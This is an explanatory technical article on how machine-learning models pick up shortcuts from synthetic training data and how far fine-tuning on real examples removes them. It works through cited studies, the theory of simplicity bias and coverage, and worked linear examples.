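# Fine-tuning on real data to remove shortcuts learned from synthetic training data

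## Synthetic data, shortcuts and fine-tuning

Synthetic data are artificial examples used to train a machine-learning model when real ones are scarce, expensive or private. Examples include a rendered picture of a scratched toy car and a correct computer program into which a script has inserted a bug. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to anything produced by a software simulator, data augmentation (altering existing examples) or a generative model. Developers often train a model on many synthetic examples first and then continue training on a smaller number of real ones, a stage called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is partly meant to stop the model from relying on shortcuts, which are regularities that synthetic examples contain and real ones lack. A model that relies on them scores well on synthetic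 test examples but performs badly in use.

### Why and how people make artificial examples

Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann (2026), in *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception*, cite factory inspection as a case where data are the bottleneck. Few parts have defects and only an expert can mark them, so collections of real defects stay small and imbalanced. Human labellers cannot produce some labels at all. A strawberry-picking robot needs the exact three-dimensional position and orientation of each fruit, which nobody can read off a photograph, but the program that places a digital strawberry in a scene already has those values. Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, add that people make mistakes in tedious labelling work, that rare categories have too few examples, and that artificial records can protect privacy by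 replacing personal ones.

Simulation builds the scene in software. ScratchSim, a system that Sinha and colleagues discuss, renders images from a geometric model of a part, randomly generated scratches, a model of the material and random surroundings. The label, which marks where the scratch lies, comes from the same parameters used to draw the scratch. The images vary only in ways that somebody modelled, so they only approximate the texture and sensor noise of a particular camera's images.

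Rules can also produce synthetic data by altering real items. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) took about 150,000 correct functions per type of bug from open-source projects and broke each with a small random edit, such as replacing a variable with another from the same part of the program. For this type of bug, they had 147,409 synthetic examples to train on, and they found 626 real ones in the projects' edit histories.

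In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used thirteen text-to-image generators, released between 2022 and 2025, to make pictures of 200 object classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained classifiers on these pictures alone and tested them on real photographs. When the prompts were class names, pictures from the newer generators looked better but produced worse classifiers. Performance also declined with newer generators in a companion test on object detection. Average precision was 20.2 after training on real photographs, 11.9 after training on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and 3.1 after training on pictures from Qwen-Image (2025).

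Language models can also write training text. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) describes how Google prompts a large model to write chats like those people type on their phones, then trains the small models behind its Gboard keyboard on them, without reading anyone's messages. Next-word accuracy was 22.8% higher, in relative terms, than after training on web text. Google then trains these models further on real typing, under privacy protections, a step Xu and Zhang call "still critical" for launch.

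### Two distributions and the shortcuts between them

A distribution here is a population of examples together with how often each kind occurs. The model first trains on the synthetic distribution, which consists of artificial examples made by a simulator, a rule or a generative model. The real distribution consists of the inputs the model will receive in use. Odunlami and colleagues write *Q* for the synthetic distribution and *P* for the real one, and assume that both share a labelling rule, so the same picture would get the same label in either. The two then differ only in which inputs occur and how often. This assumption suits renderings, whose labels are exact by construction, better than generated images, which do not always match their prompts.

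Suppose a renderer leaves a thin bright rim around every scratch it draws. In the renderings, 95 of every 100 image patches with a bright rim contain a scratch. In photographs from the factory, bright rims come mostly from lamps reflected in the paint, and 10 of every 100 patches with a rim contain a scratch, the same share as among patches without a rim. The rim is a *cue*, a property of the input that a model can detect. The rule "a rim means a scratch" is a *shortcut*, a learned rule that uses a cue that predicts the label on the synthetic distribution but not on the real one. (Many authors use the term "spurious pattern" or "spurious correlation".) Broken paint predicts a scratch on both distributions, so it is a *core feature*.

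In symbols, with *c* for the cue and *y* for the label, the clean case is

*Q*(*y* | *c*) ≠ *Q*(*y*), while *P*(*y* | *c*) = *P*(*y*).

This is compatible with a shared labelling rule. The rule assigns a label to a whole picture, while *Q*(*y* | *c*) averages over all the pictures that contain the cue, and these pictures differ between the renderer and the factory. A model that will only ever see renderings benefits from using the rim. In practice the difference is seldom this sharp, and a cue may keep some weak predictive value on real data while the model relies on it far too heavily.

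Older definitions of shortcuts are based on the task people intended the model to learn. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on test data like the training data but fail on data that differ systematically from it. In their toy example, a network has to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learned the positions, and did no better than chance once position no longer went with shape. Networks tend to learn whichever predictive property is easiest. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature irrelevant to the intended task. Water behind a duck is therefore irrelevant if the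 task is to recognise the bird by its body, but relevant if the task is to recognise the habitat.

A feature can be spurious under the survey's definition but not under the one relative to two distributions. If ducks sit on water as reliably in the photographs a model will be used on as in its synthetic training set, the water is spurious by the survey's definition, but it predicts the label on both distributions. Fine-tuning on such photographs does not train the model to stop using the water.

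### Failures that are not shortcuts

Random noise does not predict the label in any data. For example, camera sensor grain is as common in images of scratched parts as in images of undamaged ones. A model can memorise the grain in particular training images, but this fails even on new images from the same renderer, where a shortcut still works.

A wrong label is an error in the training data, as when an inspector marks a hair on the lens as a scratch. A model can learn a shortcut without any such error, and the model with the bright-rim rule may have trained on flawless labels. A shortcut also differs from a plain lack of skill. A detector that cannot resolve scratches one pixel wide misses them in both renderings and photographs, and no cue is involved.

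A gap between synthetic and real performance is therefore a reason to suspect a shortcut, but it doesn't prove there is one. He et al. tested a bug detector that was nearly perfect on synthetic bugs by replacing those in the test set with real ones. Precision (the share of alarms that are correct) fell by 7% and recall (the share of bugs found) by 56%. When they then added a realistic amount of correct code, precision dropped to 3%. That last drop can be explained without a shortcut, because correct programs can outnumber buggy ones by about 2,000 to 1. At that ratio, a detector that catches every bug and raises a false alarm on just 1% of correct programs produces about twenty false alarms for each true one. The fall in recall is harder to explain, because the model may have relied on marks of the artificial edits, or its training data may have lacked the kinds of bugs programmers really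 make.

### Fine-tuning

A neural network computes its answers with a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Gradient descent, the usual training method, measures the error on some examples with a loss function *L*, works out for each weight which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves all the weights a small step that way:

*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L*(*w*).

It repeats this many times. The learning rate *η* sets the length of the step.

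*Real fine-tuning* applies the same procedure to real labelled examples, starting with the weights from the synthetic stage. This starting point makes the learning rate especially important. A high rate can overwrite much of what the model learned from the synthetic data, whether useful or not, while a very low one may leave the model close to where it started, with the shortcut intact.

Developers also choose which weights to update. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) describes a model as *f*(*x*) = *v*ᵀ*g*(*x*). The lower layers *g* turn the input into a list of features, and the last layer *v* gives each feature a weight and adds them up. *Full fine-tuning* changes both *v* and *g*. *Last-layer retraining*, which the paper calls linear probing, freezes *g* and changes only *v*. *Last Layer Re-Training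 is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) uses this method to correct shortcuts, by retraining the last layer on a small set of examples in which the cue does not predict the label. This amounts to a logistic regression and takes minutes on one graphics processor, even for large image models. In the scratch detector, it could lower the weight on a feature that responds to bright rims, but the lower layers would still compute that feature.

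Real examples differ in what they can correct. A photograph of a defect-free part with a bright reflection is a *contradicting example*, because the cue is present but the label differs from the one the shortcut predicts. Photographs taken under diffuse light, with no bright rims, are *uninformative examples*, because they lack the cue and so cannot contradict the shortcut. Fine-tuning may also cause *forgetting*, the loss of abilities unrelated to the shortcut, such as detecting a scratch shape that is common in the renderings but missing from the photographs. *Mixed training* uses synthetic and real examples together instead of one after the other.

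### Three measurements

*Synthetic accuracy* is the share of held-out synthetic examples that the model answers correctly. *Real accuracy* is the same share for held-out real examples. A *counterfactual test* changes either the cue or the core feature in an input, leaves the other alone, and records whether the model's answer changes.

Accuracy on synthetic data cannot expose a shortcut that also works on that data. In the stars-and-moons task of Geirhos and colleagues, rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all pass a test drawn from the training distribution. Odunlami and colleagues gave an extreme example using generated copies of ImageNet photographs of bears and big cats. They trained a classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and real images with inverted labels. Its error rate was as low as 0.5% on synthetic images and 99.25% on real ones. Ordinary training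 would almost certainly never produce such a model. When they trained 90 different architectures on synthetic images alone, synthetic and real error were positively correlated, with an *r*² of up to 0.92 for one generator. Synthetic accuracy is therefore a fair guide for ranking ordinary models, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular model will be accurate on real images.

Users of a model care about its accuracy on real data, but that accuracy is an average. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) states that shortcuts harm performance especially in minority subpopulations, when a cue disappears or its distribution changes. If one photograph in fifty contains a misleading rim, a detector that gets all of those wrong loses only two percentage points of accuracy, which is easy to overlook.

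Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest template for the counterfactual test in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They added a box of three by three pixels to small photographs of ten kinds of object, with the position of the box depending on the kind of object. They tested models on four versions of the images: with the box, without it, with the box in a random position, and with the box in place but the photograph swapped for a random one. Placing the box at random did not affect the accuracy of a model trained without boxes, but it substantially reduced the accuracy of a model trained with them.

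Randomising a cue is often safer than deleting it. Kirichenko and colleagues used images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half as the cue, and they warn that blacking out the digit does not make the top half neutral. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a network may treat an all-black top half as a 1.

| Measurement | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic accuracy | How well the model does the synthetic task, and how that changes during fine-tuning | Whether its answers rest on the cue or on the core feature |
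| Real accuracy | How well the model does on inputs like those it will meet | Why it fails; a shortcut whose cue is rare in the test set |
| Counterfactual test | Whether the answers depend on a cue that the tester knows and can edit | Cues nobody has thought of; whether a cue that no longer affects the answers is still represented inside the network |

Training a model on synthetic data and then fine-tuning it on real data raises the questions of whether fine-tuning removes the shortcut and how much accuracy the model loses on synthetic data. A drop in that accuracy may come from losing the shortcut, from forgetting, or from both.

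## How synthetic data teach patterns that fail on real data

Cues can enter synthetic data because the process that generates each example starts from its label. A text-to-image generator works from the class name, and a language model writes a sentence to fit the label in its prompt. Any difference in how the process generates examples for different labels can then predict the label in the synthetic data, even if it doesn't in real data. For example, a renderer may draw a bright rim around each scratch it adds.

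### Traces left by the generator

Image generators leave artifacts such as blurred edges, checkerboard patterns and odd fine texture. An artifact that is equally common in every class does not predict the class. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) treats the artifacts of a frozen generator as nearly constant across classes, so they distinguish synthetic images from real ones but not bears from cats. These artifacts become a shortcut to the class if some classes have mostly synthetic images and others mostly real ones. When all the training images are synthetic, the harmful artifacts are those that vary with the class and those that overwrite the details that distinguish the classes.

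Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, tried to separate the damage done by artifacts from the damage done by wrong content. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model pretrained on captioned web pictures, to recognise types of aircraft. With 139,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 68.7%. With the same number of real photographs, which they retrieved from the collection that Stable Diffusion itself had trained on, it rose to 82.7%. (In each case they fitted a new last layer to real aircraft photographs before testing.)

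They then made hybrid images by adding random noise, with a strength between 0 and 1, to the retrieved photographs and using Stable Diffusion to remove it. At low strengths, a hybrid keeps the content of the photograph but picks up the generator's artifacts. At higher strengths, the generator redraws more of the picture, and from about 0.6 it damaged details such as engines and rear wheels. On aircraft, hybrids of every strength produced worse classifiers than the untouched photographs. On ImageNet, where the classes are broader, accuracy fell little until the strength reached 0.5. Even at 0.5, the hybrids were better training data than fully synthetic pictures, so artifacts explain only part of the gap between synthetic and real data. Wrong content probably explains much of the rest. For instance, an Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but Stable Diffusion often got the engines or wheels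 wrong.

This experiment shows that artifacts lower accuracy, but not whether the classifiers used them as cues. Blur that hides the shape of an engine also lowers accuracy, because it removes a core feature. Distinguishing these two causes would require a counterfactual test, such as adding the artifact to a real test photograph and checking whether the classifier's answer changes.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues studied newer generators and traced the problem mainly to texture. They trained some classifiers on depth maps, which keep the shapes in an image but drop its texture, and others on patches of nine by nine pixels, which keep texture but lose the overall shape. For every generator they tested, the gap between synthetic and real training data was much wider for texture than for shape. Fine detail also became less realistic in newer models. This matters because convolutional networks,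 a common type of image classifier, rely heavily on texture.

### Regularities of the generating rule

A script or renderer produces only the variation that its programmer wrote into it. A script that inserts bugs makes a few kinds of edit, and a renderer without lamps makes no reflections. In *Synthetic Stimuli, Real Gains*, Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (2025) made pictures with about the simplest rule possible, a single coloured shape on a black background. They fine-tuned five vision-language models, which take an image and a text as input, on 1,296 of these pictures. The models had to tell which of nine regions of a picture contained the object named in a question. The researchers tested the models on 3,888 synthetic pictures with new combinations of colour and shape, and on 8,548 questions about photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. For comparison, they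 also fine-tuned the same models on 1,296 COCO photographs, balanced by position and type of object.

| Model | Synthetic accuracy, before and after synthetic training | Accuracy on photographs, before and after synthetic training | Accuracy on photographs after training on balanced photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 42% → 100% | 30% → 43% | 67% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67% → 100% | 45% → 65% | 64% |
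| Molmo | 62% → 96% | 37% → 58% | 45% |
| Qwen2-VL | 61% → 99% | 39% → 60% | 61% |
| CLIP | 12% → 100% | 22% → 22% | 36% |

The generating rule leaves only one thing in each picture that is not black, so a model can take a shortcut and find it without using the name in the question. This shortcut fails on COCO scenes, which contain seven objects on average. CLIP seems to have learned it, since it reached 100% on the synthetic test but gained nothing on photographs. When Rizzoli and colleagues added three or five other objects to the training pictures, CLIP scored 11% on the synthetic test, which is chance level for nine regions, so it apparently learned the task only when the pictures contained no other objects.

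The extra objects had mixed effects on the other models. Three extra objects raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on photographs from 42% to 54%, and five raised Molmo's from 57% to 65%. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 65% to 60% with either three or five, and Qwen2-VL's did not improve. The single-object rule therefore seems to have limited the accuracy of only two of these four models.

Synthetic data do not always teach harmful shortcuts. Four of the five models improved by 13 to 21 points on real photographs after training on coloured shapes, and for three of them the shapes worked about as well as balanced photographs or better. Shortcuts also explain at most part of the drop from nearly 100% on synthetic pictures to between 43% and 65% on photographs. Models trained on photographs scored only 36% to 67% on the same test, so much of the drop reflects how hard the photographs are.

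### Heuristics in machine-written text

Text from a language model is often less varied than human text, so a pattern that is common in human writing could dominate synthetic text. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested this on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Models often rely on word overlap, answering "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. This works for most ordinary pairs of sentences, but it fails for "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".

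Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI, a large general collection of sentence pairs, and used it to generate 1.8 million new pairs. They started with six versions of a classifier, trained on amounts of MultiNLI data ranging from none to all 391,722 of their examples. They trained these versions further on up to 73,080 synthetic pairs and tested them on MultiNLI and on HANS, a set designed to catch models that use word overlap and similar heuristics. If the synthetic text strengthened the overlap heuristic, accuracy should have risen on MultiNLI and fallen on HANS.

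The effect was smaller than expected. The predicted pattern appeared only in the classifier that had started with 20,000 examples. The classifier trained on all of MultiNLI also lost accuracy on HANS, but the loss did not grow steadily with the amount of synthetic text. Still, in most settings the original MultiNLI pairs helped more on HANS, or harmed less, than the same number of synthetic pairs.

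Their counts suggest that the effect was small because full overlap was hardly more predictive of entailment in the synthetic text than in the original. Full overlap occurred in 3.85% of the synthetic entailment pairs and 1.64% of the original ones, but it had also become more common in pairs with the other two labels. Dividing their figures shows that entailments made up 92% of full-overlap pairs in the synthetic text and 90% in the original.

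As a check, they built a deliberately biased training set in which every entailment pair had full overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer then fell towards zero. The experiment could therefore detect a strengthened heuristic, and training on the ordinary synthetic text did not strengthen it that much. The experiment tested only one heuristic and a generator trained on the collection it was imitating. Other generators may skew their text more.

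Overlap predicts entailment about equally well in the synthetic pairs and in MultiNLI, so it is a shortcut only if the real inputs resemble HANS rather than MultiNLI.

### Real cases the generator never produces

Cases missing from synthetic data can make a cue look more reliable than it is. For example, if a renderer never draws a lamp reflected in undamaged paint, no training example contradicts the rule that a rim means a scratch.

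Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured how much of the variety in real photographs their generators missed. They represented each image by a list of features from CLIP and compared generated pictures with real photographs that had similar features. *Coverage* is the share of real photographs with at least one generated picture nearby, and *density* counts how many generated pictures fall near real photographs. A generator that produces mostly typical bears scores high on density and low on coverage. Newer generators shifted towards higher density and lower coverage, producing a narrow range of attractive pictures. Detailed captions made the pictures more useful for training, but their density was still high and their coverage low.

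### Why a network takes the cue

In the synthetic data, both the cue and the core feature predict the label, so low training error does not determine which one the network will use. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn the simplest rule that fits the data, which is called *simplicity bias*. Which rule is simplest depends on both the network and the data.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated two properties of a feature. Its *predictivity* is how reliably it indicates the label. For a feature with value *z* and a label *y* of +1 or −1, this is

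*ρ* = Pr(*y* = sign(*z*)).

A feature's *availability* is how easily the network can extract it from the input. One study generated data with one core feature and one shortcut feature, and changed availability by amplifying one feature's share of the input. To see which feature a trained network relied on, the study tested it on 900 inputs that combined all values of the two features and compared its answers with those that each feature alone would give. Because some use of a predictive cue is correct, the study then subtracted the statistically best classifier's reliance on the shortcut from the network's.

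A feature's availability could outweigh its predictivity. When a core feature was right 90% of the time and a shortcut was right 85% of the time, networks relied too much on the shortcut if its amplification was 64 times as large. Deeper networks had a stronger bias. Linear models had almost no bias, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced one. The effect also appeared when Hermann and colleagues drew images of a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the label, and made the circle larger. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on the circle's colour even when it was the less reliable of the two. Similarly, a bright rim around a scratch takes up more pixels than the thin line of broken paint inside it.

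Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, connect availability to the speed of learning. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a matrix that describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Its eigenvectors are patterns across the training examples, and each has an eigenvalue *λ*. In a very wide network trained with squared error, the error that remains along a pattern after time *t* is

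initial error × exp(−*ηλt*),

where *η* is the learning rate. Suppose the pattern for the rim has an eigenvalue ten times that of the pattern for broken paint. When the error on the rim pattern has fallen to 1% of its initial value, 63% of the error on the paint pattern remains. For linear networks, Lim and colleagues prove that patterns shared by large clusters of examples have larger eigenvalues. In biased data, most examples belong to clusters that carry the cue.

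More training does not necessarily even this out. In their simplest case, a cluster that makes up a share *π* of the data and has its centre at distance *m* from the origin receives the final weight

*w* = *πm* / (*s* + *πm*²),

where *s* is the average variance within clusters. With *m* = 1 and *s* = 1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31 and a cluster with 5% gets 0.05. With *s* = 0.01 the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. The imbalance is therefore large when examples within a cluster vary a lot, as they usually do in real data.

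This formula gives the best linear fit to the training data. Even correct training therefore produces some reliance on a common cue, because the cue reduces error on the synthetic distribution. The bias that Hermann and colleagues measured is additional, since they had already subtracted the best classifier's reliance on the cue.

Earlier work mainly blamed the tendency of standard classification training to push examples as far as possible from the decision boundary. Lim and colleagues counteract this tendency with a strong penalty on large outputs. They show that a linear network then learns the same boundary as it would with squared error, and that large clusters still dominate this boundary. On photographs of birds and celebrities, they also found that the labels a pretrained ResNet-18 had in effect learned were more available than the true ones. They identified the learned labels by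 inspecting the network's predictions, so the result supports the link between availability and use but does not show that they could have predicted the shortcut beforehand.

Text classifiers behave similarly. After Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, is trained to separate Spanish code from English prose, it sorts English code and Spanish prose by language. Repeating this test with pairs drawn from 37 text features gives each feature a *feature strength*, a number much like a chess rating. The difference between two strengths correctly predicts which feature the fine-tuned model will use in 92% of pairs that were not used to calculate the strengths. Language and odd spelling are among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy are among the weakest. A detector for lies trained on artificial examples could therefore easily learn something else that the lies have in common.

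The training objective also affects whether a model relies on a shortcut. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of the label given the input, and once a cue predicts the label well, little error remains to drive further learning. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) studies models that learn the probability of the whole input given the label, then apply Bayes' rule to classify. These models have to account for the broken paint as well as the rim, because both are part of the image.

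### What coverage guarantees

Simplicity bias describes which rule a model tends to learn. Odunlami and colleagues examine how accurate a model trained on synthetic data is guaranteed to be on real data, whichever rule it learns. They still assume that synthetic and real data share a labelling rule, and they distinguish three cases by how much of the real distribution *P* the synthetic distribution *Q* covers.

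**Real data covered.** Every kind of input that occurs in *P* also occurs in *Q*, though perhaps less often. Suppose no kind is more than *M* times as common in *P* as in *Q*. Let *D* be the average gap between the model's label probabilities and the true ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Then

*D* on *P* ≤ *M* × *D* on *Q*,

because each input counts at most *M* times as much in the real average. The excess error, meaning the errors beyond those of the best possible classifier, is at most √(2*D*). Real excess error is therefore at most √(2*M* × *D* on *Q*). More synthetic examples bring *D* on *Q* down to a floor set by the type of model, and real error benefits at the same rate, apart from a constant factor. If lamp reflections are 100 times as common in photographs as in renderings, this bound is ten times as large as it would be with matching data. With enough data and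 a flexible enough model, the few reflections in the renderings will eventually contradict the rim rule.

Odunlami and colleagues tested this with synthetic points that filled a disc and real points that lay on a ring inside it. Networks trained on either kind improved at a similar pace, but with few examples, the results of synthetic training varied much more because sometimes hardly any points landed on the ring. They recommend using many more synthetic examples than one would use if the data were real.

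Suppose some real inputs fall in a region where the synthetic distribution *Q* has probability zero. A classifier could give the best answer everywhere else and the opposite answer in this region. If the model type is flexible enough to approximate this classifier, some setting of its weights has nearly optimal error on *Q* and nearly the worst possible error on the part of the real distribution *P* that *Q* doesn't cover. For example, if labels are free of noise and the synthetic data cover 80% of real inputs, such a model could be perfect on synthetic data and wrong on 20% of real inputs.

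**Real data not covered.** The same construction now applies to all of *P*, and with noise-free labels the error on real data can come arbitrarily close to 100%, even if the two distributions look almost identical. For example, every photograph might have a rendered copy that differs only by a trace of sensor noise, which no rendering contains. The two distributions are then very close in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the examples of one must be moved to turn it into the other. But they have no image in common, so a sufficiently flexible network can treat them differently.

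In the last two cases, no score computed on synthetic data can expose the failure. The good and bad classifiers give the same output on every synthetic example, except on a set of probability zero, so they have the same training loss and the same synthetic accuracy, however large the test set. Which one training produces depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser.

A *Lipschitz condition* restores a guarantee by limiting how fast a function can change. The bad classifier has to switch its answer abruptly between a rendering and a nearly identical photograph. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's score, whose sign determines its answer, and let *f*\*(*x*) be the true log-odds of the label. Suppose that over any distance *d* the model's score changes by at most *L*·*d* and the true log-odds by at most *L*\*·*d*. Around each synthetic example that the model classifies correctly,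 there is then a safe ball of radius

*r*(*x*) = min{ |*f*(*x*)| / *L*, |*f*\*(*x*)| / *L*\* }.

Neither the model's score nor the true log-odds can change sign inside this ball, so the model is also correct there. If the model's score is 2 with *L* = 4, and the true log-odds are 3 with *L*\* = 10, the radius is 0.3, the smaller of 2/4 and 3/10. The excess error on real data is at most the probability that a real input lies outside all the safe balls. This bound holds even when *P* and *Q* do not overlap.

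The guarantee is hard to use in practice. It requires knowing how fast the true log-odds change, and the balls are small if the network's output can change quickly. Forcing the output to change more slowly enlarges the balls but can prevent the network from fitting the labels.

### The worst case and the usual case

The theorems show that bad classifiers exist, but not that training finds them. To compare the worst case with the usual one, Odunlami and colleagues started with identical real and synthetic discs of points, divided into two classes by a straight line, and gradually moved the synthetic disc away. When it moved across the line, one class disappeared from the training data and error on real points jumped almost at once to chance level. Near the jump, the best runs still performed as well as possible while the worst already performed at chance. When the disc moved along the line,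 both classes stayed in the training data and the typical network's accuracy on real points remained well above chance, even after the discs stopped overlapping. Error on real points therefore depended on the direction of the gap as well as its size, and accuracy on synthetic points did not reveal that direction.

They then took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of bear and four kinds of big cat, had a vision-language model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to four image generators. Three generators recreated the full set, while HunyuanImage 3.0 made only 1,000 pictures, for a total of 32,200. This was meant to keep the content the same, so that the real and generated pictures would differ mostly in ways the generators introduced. Even so, a network could tell them apart with almost perfect accuracy, which suggests that the synthetic pictures cover little of the real distribution.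 This evidence is indirect, since only a perfect classifier would prove that the two distributions don't overlap.

The deliberately built classifier described earlier adds to this evidence. It learned correct labels for synthetic pictures and inverted labels for real ones, with error as low as 0.5% on synthetic pictures and as high as 99.25% on real ones. If the synthetic pictures had covered the real ones, the two sets of labels would have conflicted, and no model could have learned both.

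Ordinary training gave much better results. Synthetic and real errors were correlated across the 90 architectures, with an *r*² of up to 0.92 (for Qwen-Image). The architectures came from 14 families, including convolutional networks, transformers and simpler designs, and all started from random weights. The correlation concerns how the models compare with each other, so they could all share a shortcut and lose accuracy on real photographs while keeping roughly the same order.

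If the real and synthetic pictures barely overlap, the data cannot explain why the two errors are correlated. Odunlami and colleagues attribute the correlation to the inductive biases of neural networks, the built-in tendencies that affect how a network treats inputs unlike its training examples, but leave open why these biases work so well. One of them, simplicity bias, can help or hurt performance on real images, because a network will probably apply the simple rule it learned from renderings to photographs, whether that rule relies on broken paint or bright rims.

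## What real examples can and cannot correct

Whether a shortcut survives fine-tuning on real data depends largely on how the cue appears in the real examples. Some examples contradict the shortcut (a rim on undamaged paint), and others are uninformative (no rim). The data may also contain *supporting examples*, which repeat the false correlation.

Examples that support the shortcut can be common in the fine-tuning data even if the cue predicts nothing in deployment, because people seldom collect that data at random. An inspector might switch on a lamp to photograph each scratch clearly and leave it off for undamaged parts. The lamp would then make rims correlate with scratches in the fine-tuning data, even though they don't on the production line.

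### Why a missing cue keeps its weight

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, use a linear classifier to explain why uninformative examples leave a shortcut in place. The classifier multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. For an input *x* with label *y* (0 or 1), the gradient of the usual classification loss is

(*σ*(*w*ᵀ*x*) − *y*) *x*,

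where *σ* turns the score into a probability. The part in brackets is a single number, so each training step adds a multiple of *x* to the weights. After any number of steps, the total change is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the cue is zero in every real input, it is also zero in this sum, and its weight stays exactly where synthetic training left it. More uninformative photographs or more passes through them make no difference.

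The same is true of any direction in the input space that is perpendicular to all the real inputs. Such directions always exist when there are fewer examples than features. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, state the end point for linear regression with noise-free labels, when training continues until the error is zero:

*w* = *P*⊥*w*_S + *P*∥*w*_T.

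Here *w*_S is the vector of starting weights and *w*_T is the vector of true weights for the real task. *P*∥ keeps the part of a vector that is a linear combination of the real inputs, and *P*⊥ keeps the rest. The fine-tuned model therefore matches the true weights in the directions spanned by the real inputs and keeps its starting weights in the directions orthogonal to them.

The leftover weight causes errors only if real inputs vary in directions that the fine-tuning sample missed. A large weight on rims is harmless if rims never occur in the factory, but it becomes harmful if new lamps later produce rims that were absent from the fine-tuning photographs.

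### A worked example

Suppose a model has two inputs, a core feature that always equals the label *y* (+1 or −1) and a cue *c*. The score is *w*₁*y* + *w*₂*c*, and the loss is half the squared difference between the score and *y*. Suppose also that the cue always equals *y* in the synthetic data, and that training on this data ends with *w*₁ = 0.2 and *w*₂ = 0.8. The synthetic loss is then zero, because the weights sum to 1.

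The *margin* is the score multiplied by the label, and the answer is right when the margin is positive. With a misleading cue (*c* = −*y*), the margin is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the model answers wrongly.

**The cue is always 0 in the real data.** The gradient is *w*₁ − 1 for the core weight and 0 for the cue weight, so the core weight goes to 1.0 and the cue weight stays at 0.8. The margin is now 1.8 when the cue agrees with the label and 0.2 when it misleads. The model answers correctly even with a misleading cue, but only because the core weight has grown. If a faint scratch produces a core feature of half the usual strength, the margin with a misleading cue is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and the answer is wrong again.

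**The cue is +1 or −1 at random.** Half the real examples now contradict the shortcut. The product of *y* and *c* averages to zero, so the expected gradient for the cue weight is *w*₂. Each expected step of size *η* therefore multiplies this weight by (1 − *η*). After ten steps of size 0.1, it falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.28, and it continues towards zero.

If the cue appears in only a share *p* of the real examples, still at random, the factor is (1 − *ηp*). If one photograph in fifty has a rim, the model needs more than 500 steps to make the progress it previously made in ten.

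**The cue usually agrees with the label.** If a share *q* of the real examples contradicts the shortcut and the rest support it, each step from these starting weights multiplies the cue weight by (1 − 2*qη*), where *η* is the learning rate. If 5% of the examples contradict the shortcut, ten steps lower the cue weight only to 0.72. If none do, the loss is already zero and the weights don't change.

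| Real data | Weights after ten steps (core, cue) | Weights after long training | Final margin with a misleading cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue always 0 | 0.72, 0.80 | 1.0, 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cue at random | 0.72, 0.28 | 1.0, 0 | 1.0 |
| 5% contradict, 95% support | 0.28, 0.72 | 1.0, 0 | 1.0 |
| All support | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.2, 0.8 | −0.6 |

Here, a few contradicting examples are eventually enough because the core feature always predicts the label correctly. Suppose instead that the core feature is right 90% of the time and the cue agrees with the label in 75% of the real sample, with independent errors. The best-fitting weights are then about 0.71 for the core feature and 0.21 for the cue, so even unlimited training on this sample leaves some reliance on the cue.

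### A cue that never changes

The case is harder when every real example contains the cue. If a lamp produces a rim in every photograph, then *c* = 1 throughout. The real inputs then have a component along the cue, so fine-tuning can change its weight, but the data don't show what happens when the cue changes.

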